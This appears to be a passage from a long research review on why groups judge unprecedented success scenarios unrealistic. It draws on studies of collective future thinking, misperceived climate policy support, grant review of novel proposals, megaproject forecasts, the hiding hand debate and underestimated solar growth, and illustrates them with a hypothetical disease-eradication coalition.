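Being hopeful about one's own future but worried about one's country's isn't a universal pattern. In *People from the U.S. and China think about their personal and collective future differently* (2022), Deng, Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 40 American and 38 Chinese students to list hopes and worries for themselves and their country. Across three time periods combined, the Americans listed on average 1.6 more hopes than worries for themselves and 4.5 more worries than hopes for their country. The Chinese students showed no clear difference in either case. The samples were small, and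 the researchers had dropped 23 people who left a question blank.

Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future*, ran a larger test. They suspected that Chinese participants asked to think about both their own future and their country's might feel they ought to be equally hopeful about both. So they randomly assigned 226 students and 220 other adults to imagine either personal or national events and rate each from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). For events 10 to 15 years away, the students' average rating was 5.4 for personal events and 5.7 for national ones. The other adults' averages were 5.7 and 5.8. Neither difference was significant. The data are from 2020, during the pandemic, and some participants may have been reluctant to describe a bleak future for China even when they weren't also asked about their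 own. Still, *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* also reports that Chinese participants were positive about their country's future under all three framings of the question.

How the question is asked matters in the United States too. In *Scripts, Agents, and Interpretations*, Hirst and Topçu describe their own study, in which participants imagined fifteen events in America's future and then rated them. Only 39% of the events were negative. Those participants could imagine any kind of event, whereas in the usual task people have to list worries, and worries about a country may be easier to list.

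### How deep the gloom goes

If people are gloomy about the nation only because bad news is fresh in their minds, a few cheerful examples should help. Peña and Rajaram, in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking*, tried this in four experiments with students in New York State. Before listing their hopes and worries for the United States, participants read neutral, negative or positive examples of what might happen. The positive ones included falling suicide rates and better healthcare. In the largest experiment, with 498 students, the results were:

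| Examples shown first | Average number of hopes | Average number of worries | Size of the gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.8 | 5.5 | 0.31 |
| Negative | 4.9 | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| Positive | 5.4 | 6.5 | 0.29 |

The last column shows the average gap between a person's worries and hopes, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. The positive examples hardly changed this ratio. In a smaller experiment, telling students that the positive examples came from their peers did not remove the gap either.

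Peña and Rajaram call this consistency striking, and proponents of the claim could cite it as evidence that pessimism about large groups is hard to change. But the gap is small. If the individual gaps follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that roughly three people in five lean towards worry. In all three groups, hopes made up between 44% and 46% of what the students wrote down, which is much more balanced than the work of analysts who spend nine days in ten on failure scenarios. The positive examples also gave only outcomes, such as a possible fall in suicide rates, with no account of how they might come about. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a full success scenario would have more effect.

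One explanation for the gloom is that people have different templates for a life and for a nation. According to Hirst and Topçu, people imagine a typical life as a series of new stages, such as marriage, a job and children, most of them welcome. They imagine a nation's history as a cycle of recurring wars and political conflicts. That template does not include an event that ends the cycle. The research concerns nations, so applying it to diseases is an extrapolation, but if people think about diseases in this way, they will find it natural that an outbreak returns and hard to picture the last case.

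People may also be more hopeful about their country's future if they think it controls events. In Hirst and Topçu's research, Americans who thought their nation had caused past events were more hopeful about its future. But they also cite *What lies ahead of us* (Mert, Hou and Wang, 2022), in which Americans credited their country with more control over its future than Chinese or Turkish participants did, yet the Chinese participants were the most hopeful.

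*Collectives Closer to the Self Are Anticipated to Have a Brighter Future* (Berntsen and Rubin, 2024) offers a simpler account. In three studies of about 300 people each, participants were more hopeful about a group the more central it was to their identity. When they chose the groups themselves, they rated the futures of the most central ones as more positive than negative, but they showed no such optimism about groups that meant little to them. On this account, people are optimistic about whatever they identify with, less so about more distant groups, and not especially pessimistic about collective futures. This fits the coalition well, since its founders may identify with the campaign and overrate it, while a finance ministry official who has never met them sees one more appeal for money.

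None of these participants judged a plan. Their lists show what comes to mind, but a person can list ten worries about her country and still think that a particular reform will probably work. The lists are therefore reasonably relevant evidence for the claim that success scenarios receive less attention, but weak evidence that people misjudge how likely those scenarios are.

Conversation might make the imbalance worse. Li and Szpunar (2020) report in a conference poster, *Collective Future Thinking*, that people produce more worries about their country's future when they discuss it with others. One person's worry may remind the next person of another, or hopes may sound naive in company, so people keep them to themselves. The second explanation would apply to the board member who privately likes the eradication plan, but the result is equally consistent with both.

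### Fitting this together with overrated plans

People who overrate long plans and people who dismiss strange ones could be making separate mistakes at different points. People usually overestimate the overall probability when they combine the steps, but the research on strange events suggests that they may first underestimate the probability of an unfamiliar step. Whether the final estimate is too high or too low would then depend on which mistake is larger. Three differences between the two bodies of research might determine this.

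The first is *whose plan it is*. Researchers have tested this for deadlines, where people were too optimistic about their own tasks but not about other people's, and for hopes and worries, with the exception of China. In a coalition, though, almost everyone is an outsider to most of the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four steps has a 50% chance of success, and that people give 80% to a step they are responsible for and 20% to anyone else's. Someone who ran all four steps would estimate a 41% chance that the whole plan succeeds. The laboratory's director, who is responsible only for the vaccine, would estimate 0.8 × 0.2³, or less than 1%. If the steps are independent, the correct answer is about 6%, so the same habit makes one of them far too hopeful and the other far too gloomy. No experiment discussed here has randomly assigned people to be members or reviewers of a joint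 project and compared their estimates for the whole.

Another difference is whether the plan is presented as a story or as a list. A supporter tells how the vaccine impresses the donors, whose money then persuades the armies to negotiate. A critic lists four things that all have to go right. The steps are identical, but in the story each one helps explain the next. The closest to a direct test is the heart attack question, where students made more errors if one fact could explain the other, but it involved only two facts about the present. None of these studies gave one group a long plan as a narrative and another group the same plan as a list of conditions, though this would be easy to do.

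The remaining difference is how familiar the steps are. The direct tests of this are on children, who accept a strange event more readily when they know of a similar one. For adults, the only evidence is the correlation between similarity and judged possibility. People also overrate combinations of unique events, such as a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations, but this doesn't contradict the role of familiarity, because a unique event can still be of a familiar kind. The forecasters in that experiment had seen invasions and diplomatic crises before, but probably none had seen two armies protect the same nurses for nine years.

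Familiarity might also change how people combine the steps. Suppose a board member thinks that surveillance has a 50% chance of success and that the truce is impossible. If she takes a weighted average, as many people in the marble experiments seemed to do, and puts a weight of 0.8 on the less likely step, she still gives the pair a 10% chance. But she may instead treat "impossible" as a veto, stop calculating, and give the pair no chance. She would then judge the campaign very differently from someone who gives the truce a 1% chance, although their beliefs about the truce are nearly the same. A veto would help explain why some plans receive no thought at all. This is speculation, but an experimenter could test it by including one strange step among several ordinary ones.

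A proper test of the whole proposal would vary all three differences at once. Participants would estimate the chance of each step succeeding, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded, and then the chance of the whole plan succeeding. If the proposal is right, their estimate for the whole plan will usually be higher than the product of their estimates for the steps, but their estimates for the steps will be too low when the plan is someone else's and its steps are strange. It is hard to judge whether an estimate is too low for something nobody has done. Experimenters could instead use real plans from the past that participants won't recognise, with the names removed, and include failures as well as successes. If participants overrate the strange steps too, the proposal is wrong, and the experiments on overrated plans would also apply to unprecedented goals.

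## Surveys and field studies of how groups settle what is realistic

Before a board calls the eradication plan unrealistic, its members have usually guessed what their colleagues think and read the opinions of outside experts, who judge it partly by which other plans their field takes seriously. This process can lead the board to a poorly founded conclusion even if every member judges the vaccine and the truce sensibly. Most of the evidence on this process from outside the laboratory concerns climate policy and research grants.

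### What people think others support

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most other members think. College students, for example, tend to overestimate how much other students like drinking. Board members who privately like the eradication plan but keep quiet for fear of seeming naive could be misjudging each other in the same way.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber looked for this pattern in American opinion on climate change in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022). In April and May 2021, they asked 6,119 adults to estimate the percentage of Americans who worried about climate change and the percentage who supported each of four policies. They compared these estimates with polls a Yale research programme had conducted that year using the same survey company and policy descriptions.

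| Opinion | Americans who hold it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| For a carbon tax, with equal cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| For wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| For all electricity to come from renewable sources by 2035 | 66% | 40% or 43% |
| For a Green New Deal, a large programme of clean energy and jobs | 66% | 38% |

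The fourth row has two guesses because the paper gives 39.5%, but the gap it reports for that policy implies about 43%. On each item, 79% to 88% of people guessed too low. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were off by 27 points, and people who had not finished high school by 28. People guessed no better about their own state than about the country.

Some of this error is probably vagueness, since many answers clustered around 50%, which is what someone might say if she had no idea. But vagueness can't explain all of it. Random errors of the kind in Costello and Watts's model would pull a true figure of 66% towards 50% but never below it, and the average guesses were all below 50%.

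Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats. This fits the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. The effect doesn't explain why Democrats, who mostly support these policies, also guessed that less than half the country did. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that perceptions of public opinion lag behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has shifted but no law yet reflects the change. If so, people will easily overlook support for an unprecedented goal, because that support hasn't yet produced anything they could notice. The data are correlational, though, so they can't establish the cause.

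Supporting a policy is also different from expecting it to happen. Someone can favour a carbon tax and correctly believe that Congress won't pass one. People who tell an interviewer they support something may also do nothing about it. To make support more concrete, the Global Climate Change Survey included questions about money. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that respondents guessed how many of 100 others in their country were willing to give at least 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. It measures pluralistic ignorance as the average guess minus the share of people who said they were willing themselves.

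That subtraction is fair only if everyone interprets "willing" the same way. Suppose 60% of a country's people say they would pay but only 30% actually would. A respondent who guesses 35% greatly underestimates how many people say they would pay, but she is nearly right about how many would. If the coalition wants to know whether donors will keep paying for twenty years, her guess is more useful than the survey result.

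There is some evidence that support shrinks when people have to do something. In a study of 63 countries, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, average support for climate policies was 72%, but only 57% were willing to share information about climate change on social media, which takes almost no effort. Willingness to share ranged from 18% in Latvia to 93% in Kenya. People may also exaggerate their support. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* draws on list experiments in Germany and the United States. Respondents in these experiments report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Researchers add the sensitive statement to half of the lists and compare the averages. Still, exaggeration would have to be very large to explain the American result. If the Yale polls overstated support by ten points, more than half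 of every gap in the table would remain.

Americans therefore do seem to greatly underestimate support for these policies. It is less certain whether this holds anything back. Sparkman and colleagues think the misperception could be self-fulfilling, much as the four organisations in the earlier game stay out because each doubts the others. But they measured beliefs at one time and did not test whether correcting them changes what people do. The most relevant evidence they cite for planners is an earlier study of congressional staff, whose job includes telling politicians what is realistic. Many of them underestimated support in their own district for limits on carbon pollution.

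### Grant reviewers and novel proposals

The coalition's laboratory would also need a grant, so it would have to convince reviewers who know the subject. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real competition for medical research money. They recruited 142 researchers at a leading American medical school and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores on a ten-point scale. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it.

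To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a database of about 21 million articles. A proposal that combined a hormone with a disease would score low if others had already studied the two together.

The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the topic, the applicant's publication record and features of the text such as the number of references. Scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

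The study by Boudreau and colleagues is the best-known evidence that expert reviewers mark down new ideas, but it is weaker than it sounds. The researchers could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty. Without the adjustments, the difference in scores was a quarter of a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjustments may be right, since novel proposals could have had other merits that hid a real penalty, but the raw scores alone barely show one. The proposals' true quality is also unknown, so the researchers could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average.

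*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the research, found that only a minority of the penalty for novel proposals could be due to reviewers thinking them less feasible. So the reviewers' main objection does not seem to have been that the proposals were unrealistic.

The experiment's other result is stronger because it rests on the random assignment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. The researchers think that specialists notice more problems. If the coalition's board sends the vaccine plan to vaccine chemists and the truce plan to truce negotiators, it should expect harsh reports on both. This complicates the idea that people are hopeful about their own plans and gloomy about other people's, because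 reviewers from outside a project judged it more harshly when they knew its field well. The closest experts may also have been the better judges, since they seemed more discerning about the best proposals.

Later research on grants is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Veugelers and colleagues found that the European Research Council's selection process penalised high-risk research. The same review describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which competitively funded projects were more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists. For low-status scientists the relationship was negative. Reviewers may accept a strange idea from someone they already trust. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* reports no significant association between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding in applications to the Danish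 Novo Nordisk Foundation. The paper presents this as further evidence that grants favour conventional ideas, but the lack of a significant association doesn't show that novel proposals were penalised.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from journals. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It classed a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together. Editors accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. They also favoured manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional, by a much larger margin of almost 20 points. A manuscript can meet both preferences by making one unusual connection among otherwise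 conventional references.

Grants and journals likely differ because researchers submitting a manuscript have results to show, while grant applicants can only promise them. Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss a similar theory, that novel ideas do well when their authors have the means to persuade a sceptic. The two groups of researchers also measured novelty differently, so the comparison is imperfect. If the theory is right, the coalition is at a disadvantage, because it can't show any results for eradication until it has spent a great deal of money. An early result on whichever step reviewers doubt most might help its case.

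One rejection should not discourage a laboratory much. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* cites studies in which choosing different reviewers would have changed the funding decision for 17% to 35% of proposals. Yet Boudreau and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that reviewers reject.

### How separate opinions become one verdict

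Funding agencies usually combine reviewers' opinions by averaging their scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that this works against novel ideas, which are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer. A proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3 averages 7 and loses to one that all three reviewers score at 7.5, though an agency looking for breakthroughs might well prefer the first. Averaging can't explain the penalty for novelty in Boudreau's experiment, however, because reviewers there disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others.

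Group discussion may be worse than averaging individual scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in medical grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, each reviewer saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers and could then revise her own. The researchers randomly varied whether those scores were higher or lower than hers. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

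For example, two board members might give the eradication plan 8 and 4 out of 10, then compare scores. If the first lowers their score by two points and the second raises theirs by one, the average falls from 6 to 5.5, although neither has learned anything new about the disease. The written comments in the second experiment suggest how this happens. Reviewers who saw lower scores looked for more weaknesses in the proposal, while those who saw higher scores did less to re-examine it and were more likely to write about their confidence in their first judgement.

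The experiment does not show that the lower scores were more accurate. Giving weight to a low score could be reasonable, since it may mean that someone has found a fatal flaw, and a plan that needs every step to succeed can have one. But the reviewers saw only numbers, so they could not check whether anyone had found such a flaw. A group that shares scores in this way will tend to choose the plan with the fewest visible weaknesses, which is seldom the one that needs four unprecedented successes.

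### What climate experts expect, and what they think colleagues expect

Reviewers judge one proposal at a time. Climate research is a useful case for seeing how a whole field settles what is realistic, because its experts have published both their scenarios and what they personally expect.

*Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2022 survey of 211 contributors to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Each respondent estimated four outcomes and then guessed their colleagues' average estimate.

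| Outcome | Median of authors' own estimates | Median guess at colleagues' average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest warming by 2100 | 2.7 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Chance of at least 3 °C by 2100 | 50% | 50% |
| Year in which net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero | 2075 | 2070 |
| Carbon dioxide removed from the air in 2050 | 5 billion tonnes | 6 billion tonnes |

These experts judged their colleagues' opinions about right, whereas the American public misjudged its own by more than 20 points. The experts erred only in the last two rows, where they slightly overestimated their colleagues' optimism. This counts against the idea that most experts are secretly optimistic. If the coalition's board is like the IPCC's authors, its members probably aren't hiding much hope from one another. However, only 23% of the invited authors took part, and people who write reports together for years may know each other's views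 unusually well.

Individual authors were less accurate than the group. Those who expected the most warming tended to think their colleagues also expected a lot, and those who expected little tended to think their colleagues did too. The correlations between authors' own estimates and their guesses about colleagues ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, compared with an average of 0.31 in an older review of such studies. So an expert who tells a journalist that "nobody in the field believes" in a target may be describing mostly her own opinion.

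The respondents' answers about net zero and warming are also hard to reconcile. In the IPCC's scenarios, reaching net zero around 2075 goes with about 2 °C of warming, but most respondents expected considerably more. Wynes and colleagues suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that people answer more optimistically when a question describes an achievement, such as reaching net zero, than when it describes a harm. This is only a guess, but if it is correct, a board's view of what is realistic will depend partly on whether someone asks when the disease will disappear or how many people it will still be killing.

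### The pathways that modellers left out

Of the authors surveyed, 86% expected warming to exceed 2 °C. Even so, researchers in their field have written many scenarios in which it stops at 1.5 °C. *Energy requirements and carbon emissions for a low-carbon energy transition* analyses fourteen of them. This counts against the claim that planners always neglect success they consider unlikely. Governments had put the 1.5 °C goal into the Paris Agreement of 2015, so modellers could work out how to reach it without defending it as realistic. The coalition might get its success scenario in the same way if the donors asked for one.

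Keyßer and Lenzen (2021), in *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways*, point out that the scenarios in IPCC reports all assume continued economic growth. To meet the 1.5 °C target while the economy grows, these scenarios rely on unprecedented technological change and on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Modellers had neglected "degrowth" scenarios, in which strict climate policy makes economic output fall. Keyßer and Lenzen compared some of these with the IPCC's scenarios in a simplified model of fuel, energy and emissions, and found that degrowth reduced many of the main risks to feasibility and sustainability.

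The omission was narrower than it may sound. Two of the IPCC's four illustrative pathways have falling energy demand and phase out more than half of fossil fuel energy by 2040. But a country can use less energy without its economy shrinking, for example by insulating its houses.

Modellers reasonably reply that political feasibility has to constrain scenarios. A modeller who assumes that voters will accept falling incomes for decades might as well assume they will accept anything, and her scenario won't help a minister who has to win an election. A model of fuel and emissions also can't show how a shrinking economy would pay its pensions.

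The weakness of this reply is that modellers have not been equally strict about technology. By one estimate that Wynes and colleagues cite, meeting the Paris targets probably requires removing at least 5 to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, which nobody has come close to doing. The field therefore assumed an unprecedented achievement by engineers and mostly left out unprecedented achievements by governments and voters. One practical reason is that engineers can give modellers a cost per tonne, while no one can give them a comparable figure for political change. But ease of modelling is not evidence about which achievement is more likely. A better test would be to compare the assumed speed of each change with the historical record.

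Degrowth also illustrates the difference between what people can't do and what they won't do. A modeller could report what would happen if governments chose to shrink their economies, and say separately that she thinks they are very unlikely to do so. If she leaves the pathway out because she thinks it unlikely, readers don't see what it would lead to.

Leaving a scenario out matters more if inclusion would make it more credible. Wynes and colleagues cite two papers by Beck and Mahony to support the view that the IPCC's modelling choices shape political decisions and may influence which technologies people develop. Researchers who study floods or harvests need scenarios as inputs and take them from the existing set. Their studies add detail to those scenarios, while an omitted one remains less developed and so may look less credible. The IPCC attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so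 readers may also take inclusion as a sign that a scenario is realistic. A judgment that a scenario is unrealistic could plausibly sustain itself in this way, but researchers would need to compare similar scenarios, some included and some not, to show how large the effect is.

Nor does the process favour failure scenarios in every case. The IPCC has indicated that its worst-case emissions scenario has become implausible.

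### What a false hope costs a professional

Experts may also avoid success scenarios because of what happens to them when they are wrong. Suppose an analyst at the international health agency promotes a success scenario. If the campaign works, she shares the credit with thousands of people and gains 1 unit of reputation. If it fails, people remember her as naive and she loses 4. She benefits on average only if:

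p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

which means that *p*, the chance of success, must exceed 80%. Now suppose that she issues a warning instead. A false alarm costs her 1 unit, but if the disaster comes she gains 4 for having seen it. Warning is worthwhile for her whenever the chance of disaster is above 20%. With these invented numbers, an analyst whose beliefs are perfectly accurate will write about a failure that has a one-in-four chance and say nothing about a success that has a three-in-four chance. Success scenarios would then get less attention even though nobody misjudged them.

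Plenty of testimony supports this kind of claim. Teplitskiy and colleagues quote Raynard Kington, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, who said that the American funding system "probably provides disincentives to funding really transformative research". *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* reports group discussions in which researchers complained that funders praise risky ideas but pay for safe ones, so applicants design projects to win money. But people who have lost grant competitions have a motive to say this, and none of the testimony measures how a failed ambitious project affects a career.

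The experiments with grant reviewers offer only limited support. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were protecting their own interests, for instance by marking down novel proposals close to their own work, and found none. Lane and colleagues suggest that reviewers fear seeming too lenient. But their reviewers gave more weight to criticism even though they were anonymous to one another, so fear of colleagues' ridicule can't be the main reason they did so. They might have been protecting their view of themselves as experts, or they might have paid more attention to bad news, as people often do.

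Some professional incentives even work against warnings. One hypothesis is that norms of restraint make climate scientists play down alarming results. Wynes and colleagues found that authors slightly overestimated their colleagues' optimism, which they see as weak support for this hypothesis. If scientists avoid drama in general, they will be reluctant to describe either a catastrophe or a triumph. Incentives also depend on a person's role. Grant applicants gain by raising hopes, and *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* finds that promotional language plays a distinctive part in funding decisions. The laboratory's director and the official who reads her application could hold the same beliefs about the vaccine and still have good reasons to write very different reports about it.

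Delayed recognition probably adds to the problem. *Bias against Novelty in Science* reports that novel papers vary more in how often they are cited and tend to be recognized late. A reviewer who backs an unusual project may therefore have changed jobs before its success is clear.

Donors who reject a campaign that would have worked may never find out that they were wrong, because the disease continues as before and nobody has any reason to question the decision. If they fund a campaign that fails, everyone can see the failure and ask who approved it.

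## Statistics on past projects and forecasts

When donors approve a campaign rather than reject it, anyone can later compare its forecasts with the results. Researchers have done this for thousands of large projects and found that forecasts were too optimistic far more often than too pessimistic. Solar power forecasts, however, were too pessimistic for years.

### What large projects promised and delivered

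Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies large projects, has assembled what is probably the biggest database of this kind. It contains more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in the magazine strategy+business. Flyvbjerg and his co-author on *How Big Things Get Done* give the main results on the website Next Big Idea Club. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

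| Result | Share of all projects | Share of those in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| On budget | 48% | |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% | 18% |
| On budget, on time and with the expected benefits | 0.5% | 6% |

The 0.5% could be read as the chance of three independent successes. Flyvbjerg's earlier overview, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), multiplied rough shares of one project in ten on budget, one in ten on schedule and one in ten with the promised benefits to get one in a thousand. If each share were two in ten, the product would be eight in a thousand. The newer figure of five in a thousand lies between these.

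But almost half of projects in the newer database finished on budget, so the old inputs no longer fit. Replacing the budget share with 48% and keeping the old shares for finishing on time and delivering benefits gives 0.48%, very close to the observed 0.5%. This match is probably luck, because the calculation mixes two sets of figures, and delays and overspending often have the same cause, such as a contractor going bankrupt. A proper test of whether the three outcomes are independent would need the share of *all* projects that finished on time and the share that delivered their benefits, both from the sample that produced the 0.5%.

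The coalition's board should not use 0.5% as the base rate for eradication, because by that measure a project fails if it misses any one of its targets, even if it does what people built it to do. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, but astronomers now use it to observe some of the most distant galaxies known. An eradication campaign that took thirty years instead of twenty would also count as a failure, even though it eradicated the disease. The database is good evidence of how well people forecast, but much weaker evidence of how often they reach their goals.

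Forecasts were also much worse for some kinds of project than for others. ENR's *Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, a trade press report on a later study by Flyvbjerg's group, says that benefit forecasts were fairly accurate for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants. Benefits fell short of forecasts by an average of 34% for rail and 58% for rapid bus lines. The researchers warned that they had little data on benefits for most types of project.

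### Optimism, lying or selection

Flyvbjerg attributes these errors partly to honest optimism and partly to promoters lying to get their projects approved. To the extent that promoters lie, the forecasts don't show what anyone believed. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) offers another explanation that doesn't assume anyone is biased or dishonest.

Suppose a transport ministry is considering ten railways, each of which would cost $1 billion. Its forecasters estimate $800 million for five and $1.2 billion for the other five, so their average forecast is exactly right. But the ministry builds only the five with the low forecasts, and all five go 25% over budget. The five forecasts that were too high never enter a database of completed projects, because nobody builds those railways.

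Eliasson and Fosgerau show that this bias inevitably arises whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead. The share of actual overruns it explains depends on how much forecasts vary by chance and how strictly ministries use them to select projects. The working paper, *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013), gives examples from a project database in which the effect may be substantial. It also finds that comparing forecast benefits with forecast costs is still a useful way to choose projects, even when both forecasts are very uncertain.

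The size of an overrun also depends on which forecast a researcher starts from. Eliasson's *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* follows Swedish transport projects from early planning to completion. Cost estimates rose considerably during planning, but for projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the estimates at the final decision were close to the final costs on average. The early estimates were therefore much more optimistic than those at the final decision.

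Researchers have argued bitterly over how to measure cost overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) argue in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* that a well-known paper by Flyvbjerg and two co-authors reached unfounded conclusions. Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and colleagues (2018) criticised that attack in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, and listed measuring from inconsistent starting points and discarding outliers among the field's bad practices.

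The manager of a newly approved project should expect overruns whatever the explanation, but the explanation matters more for the claim about neglect. If selection caused all the overruns, forecasters would underrate projects as often as they overrate them, but most of the underrated projects would not get built.

### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them. In a 1967 book on eleven development projects, he proposed that a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties from planners, who would otherwise never dare to start. Once committed, they turn out to be more inventive than they expected. One of his favourite examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that was meant to run on bamboo. When 85% of the bamboo died, the managers found other sources of pulp.

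If Hirschman is right, a planner who corrects only her estimate of the difficulties will become too pessimistic. The coalition's negotiators could list every obstacle to a truce in advance, but not the compromises someone will think of after the talks stall.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the hiding hand idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They reasoned that if the hiding hand were typical, benefits would usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. On average, costs were 39% above forecast and benefits were 10% below. Only 327 projects had data on both. The hiding hand fitted 22% of these, including Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45% over forecast but use was 90% over. They assigned the other 78% to a "malevolent" hiding hand, under which planners overrate the benefits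 and underrate the costs. They also found no sign that planners had learned from experience, since cost overruns did not shrink over the decades.

These results count against Hirschman's theory, but the disappointing 78% probably includes many projects that were still worth building. If planners expect a bridge's benefits to be twice its costs, and it then has the average cost overrun and benefit shortfall, its benefits are still about 1.3 times its costs.

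Hirschman's defenders replied in 2018. *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding* (Lepenies 2018) argues that a statistical test is the wrong way to judge qualitative work like Hirschman's. *The Hiding Hand* (Room 2018) accepts that Hirschman argued his case poorly but maintains that much of his approach is still valuable. *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika 2018) presents new data on 161 World Bank-funded projects and finds the hiding hand about four times as common as the malevolent hiding hand.

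Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, objects that Ika's data came from project supervisors, who rated projects from memory on a seven-point scale. Ika counted scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would classify 57% of projects as successes. This is a serious flaw. Flyvbjerg also objects that Ika's result would overturn Nobel Prize-winning research, but this objection is weaker because a well-supported theory can still fail in a new sample.

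In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) calculated the value of the electricity from 43 dams over their whole lives instead of relying on memory. On average, costs were 55% above forecast and benefits were 81% above forecast. This result supports the hiding hand by Flyvbjerg's own test, which is whether benefits exceed their forecast by more than costs do. Of the 23 dams that went more than 10% over budget, 14 were still worth more than they cost.

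| Test | Projects | Measure of benefits | Hiding hand | Malevolent hiding hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 | Use in the first year | 22% | 78% |
| Ika | 161 | Supervisors' ratings from memory | 13% | 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 | Value of electricity over the dam's life | 33% | 21% |

The percentages in the last two rows don't add up to 100 because those studies put projects without large cost overruns in separate categories. The dam study also used a looser definition of the hiding hand, which included any over-budget dam that was worth building, even if it was much less valuable than its planners had promised. Because the researchers valued electricity at the cost of generating it from fossil fuels, a rise in fuel prices would be mistaken for ingenuity. They caution that the World Bank probably appraises its projects more carefully than most funders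 do.

In their dam study, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins warn that an agency will abandon many worthwhile projects if it raises its cost forecasts to match past overruns but ignores how benefits turn out. Most of the projects in these studies were familiar kinds, such as railways and dams, so the tests can't show whether ingenuity matters more for something nobody has done before.

### Solar power

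Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues (2017) found in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* that energy models had consistently underestimated how much solar power people would install. In *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, a guest article for Carbon Brief, Creutzig compares actual growth with projections by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, and by the environmental group Greenpeace, and both were too low. Greenpeace was not hostile to solar power, so hostility can't be the whole explanation for the underestimates.

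Creutzig and colleagues attribute solar's growth to rapid technological learning, in which costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, and to policies that specifically supported solar. These causes can reinforce each other. Subsidies raise sales, higher sales lower the price, and a lower price makes the subsidies cheaper for the next government to continue. A forecaster who treats these causes as independent will guess too low, like the forecaster who gave each of the coalition's steps an independent 50% chance. Errors in the growth rate also compound. Growth of 15% a year multiplies capacity by four in ten years, while growth of 30% multiplies it by almost fourteen.

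Some of the error may have come from policy changes rather than technology, since a projection that includes only existing policies will be too low if governments add new ones.

A single technology can't show that forecasters are usually too pessimistic, especially one that became well known because they got it wrong. Similar projections gave a large role to coal plants that capture and bury their carbon dioxide, but these have spread far more slowly than solar panels. Modellers may therefore have underestimated one unfamiliar technology and overestimated another. Solar power also didn't require joint success in the coalition's sense, because a panel in Spain works whether or not anyone in India installs one.

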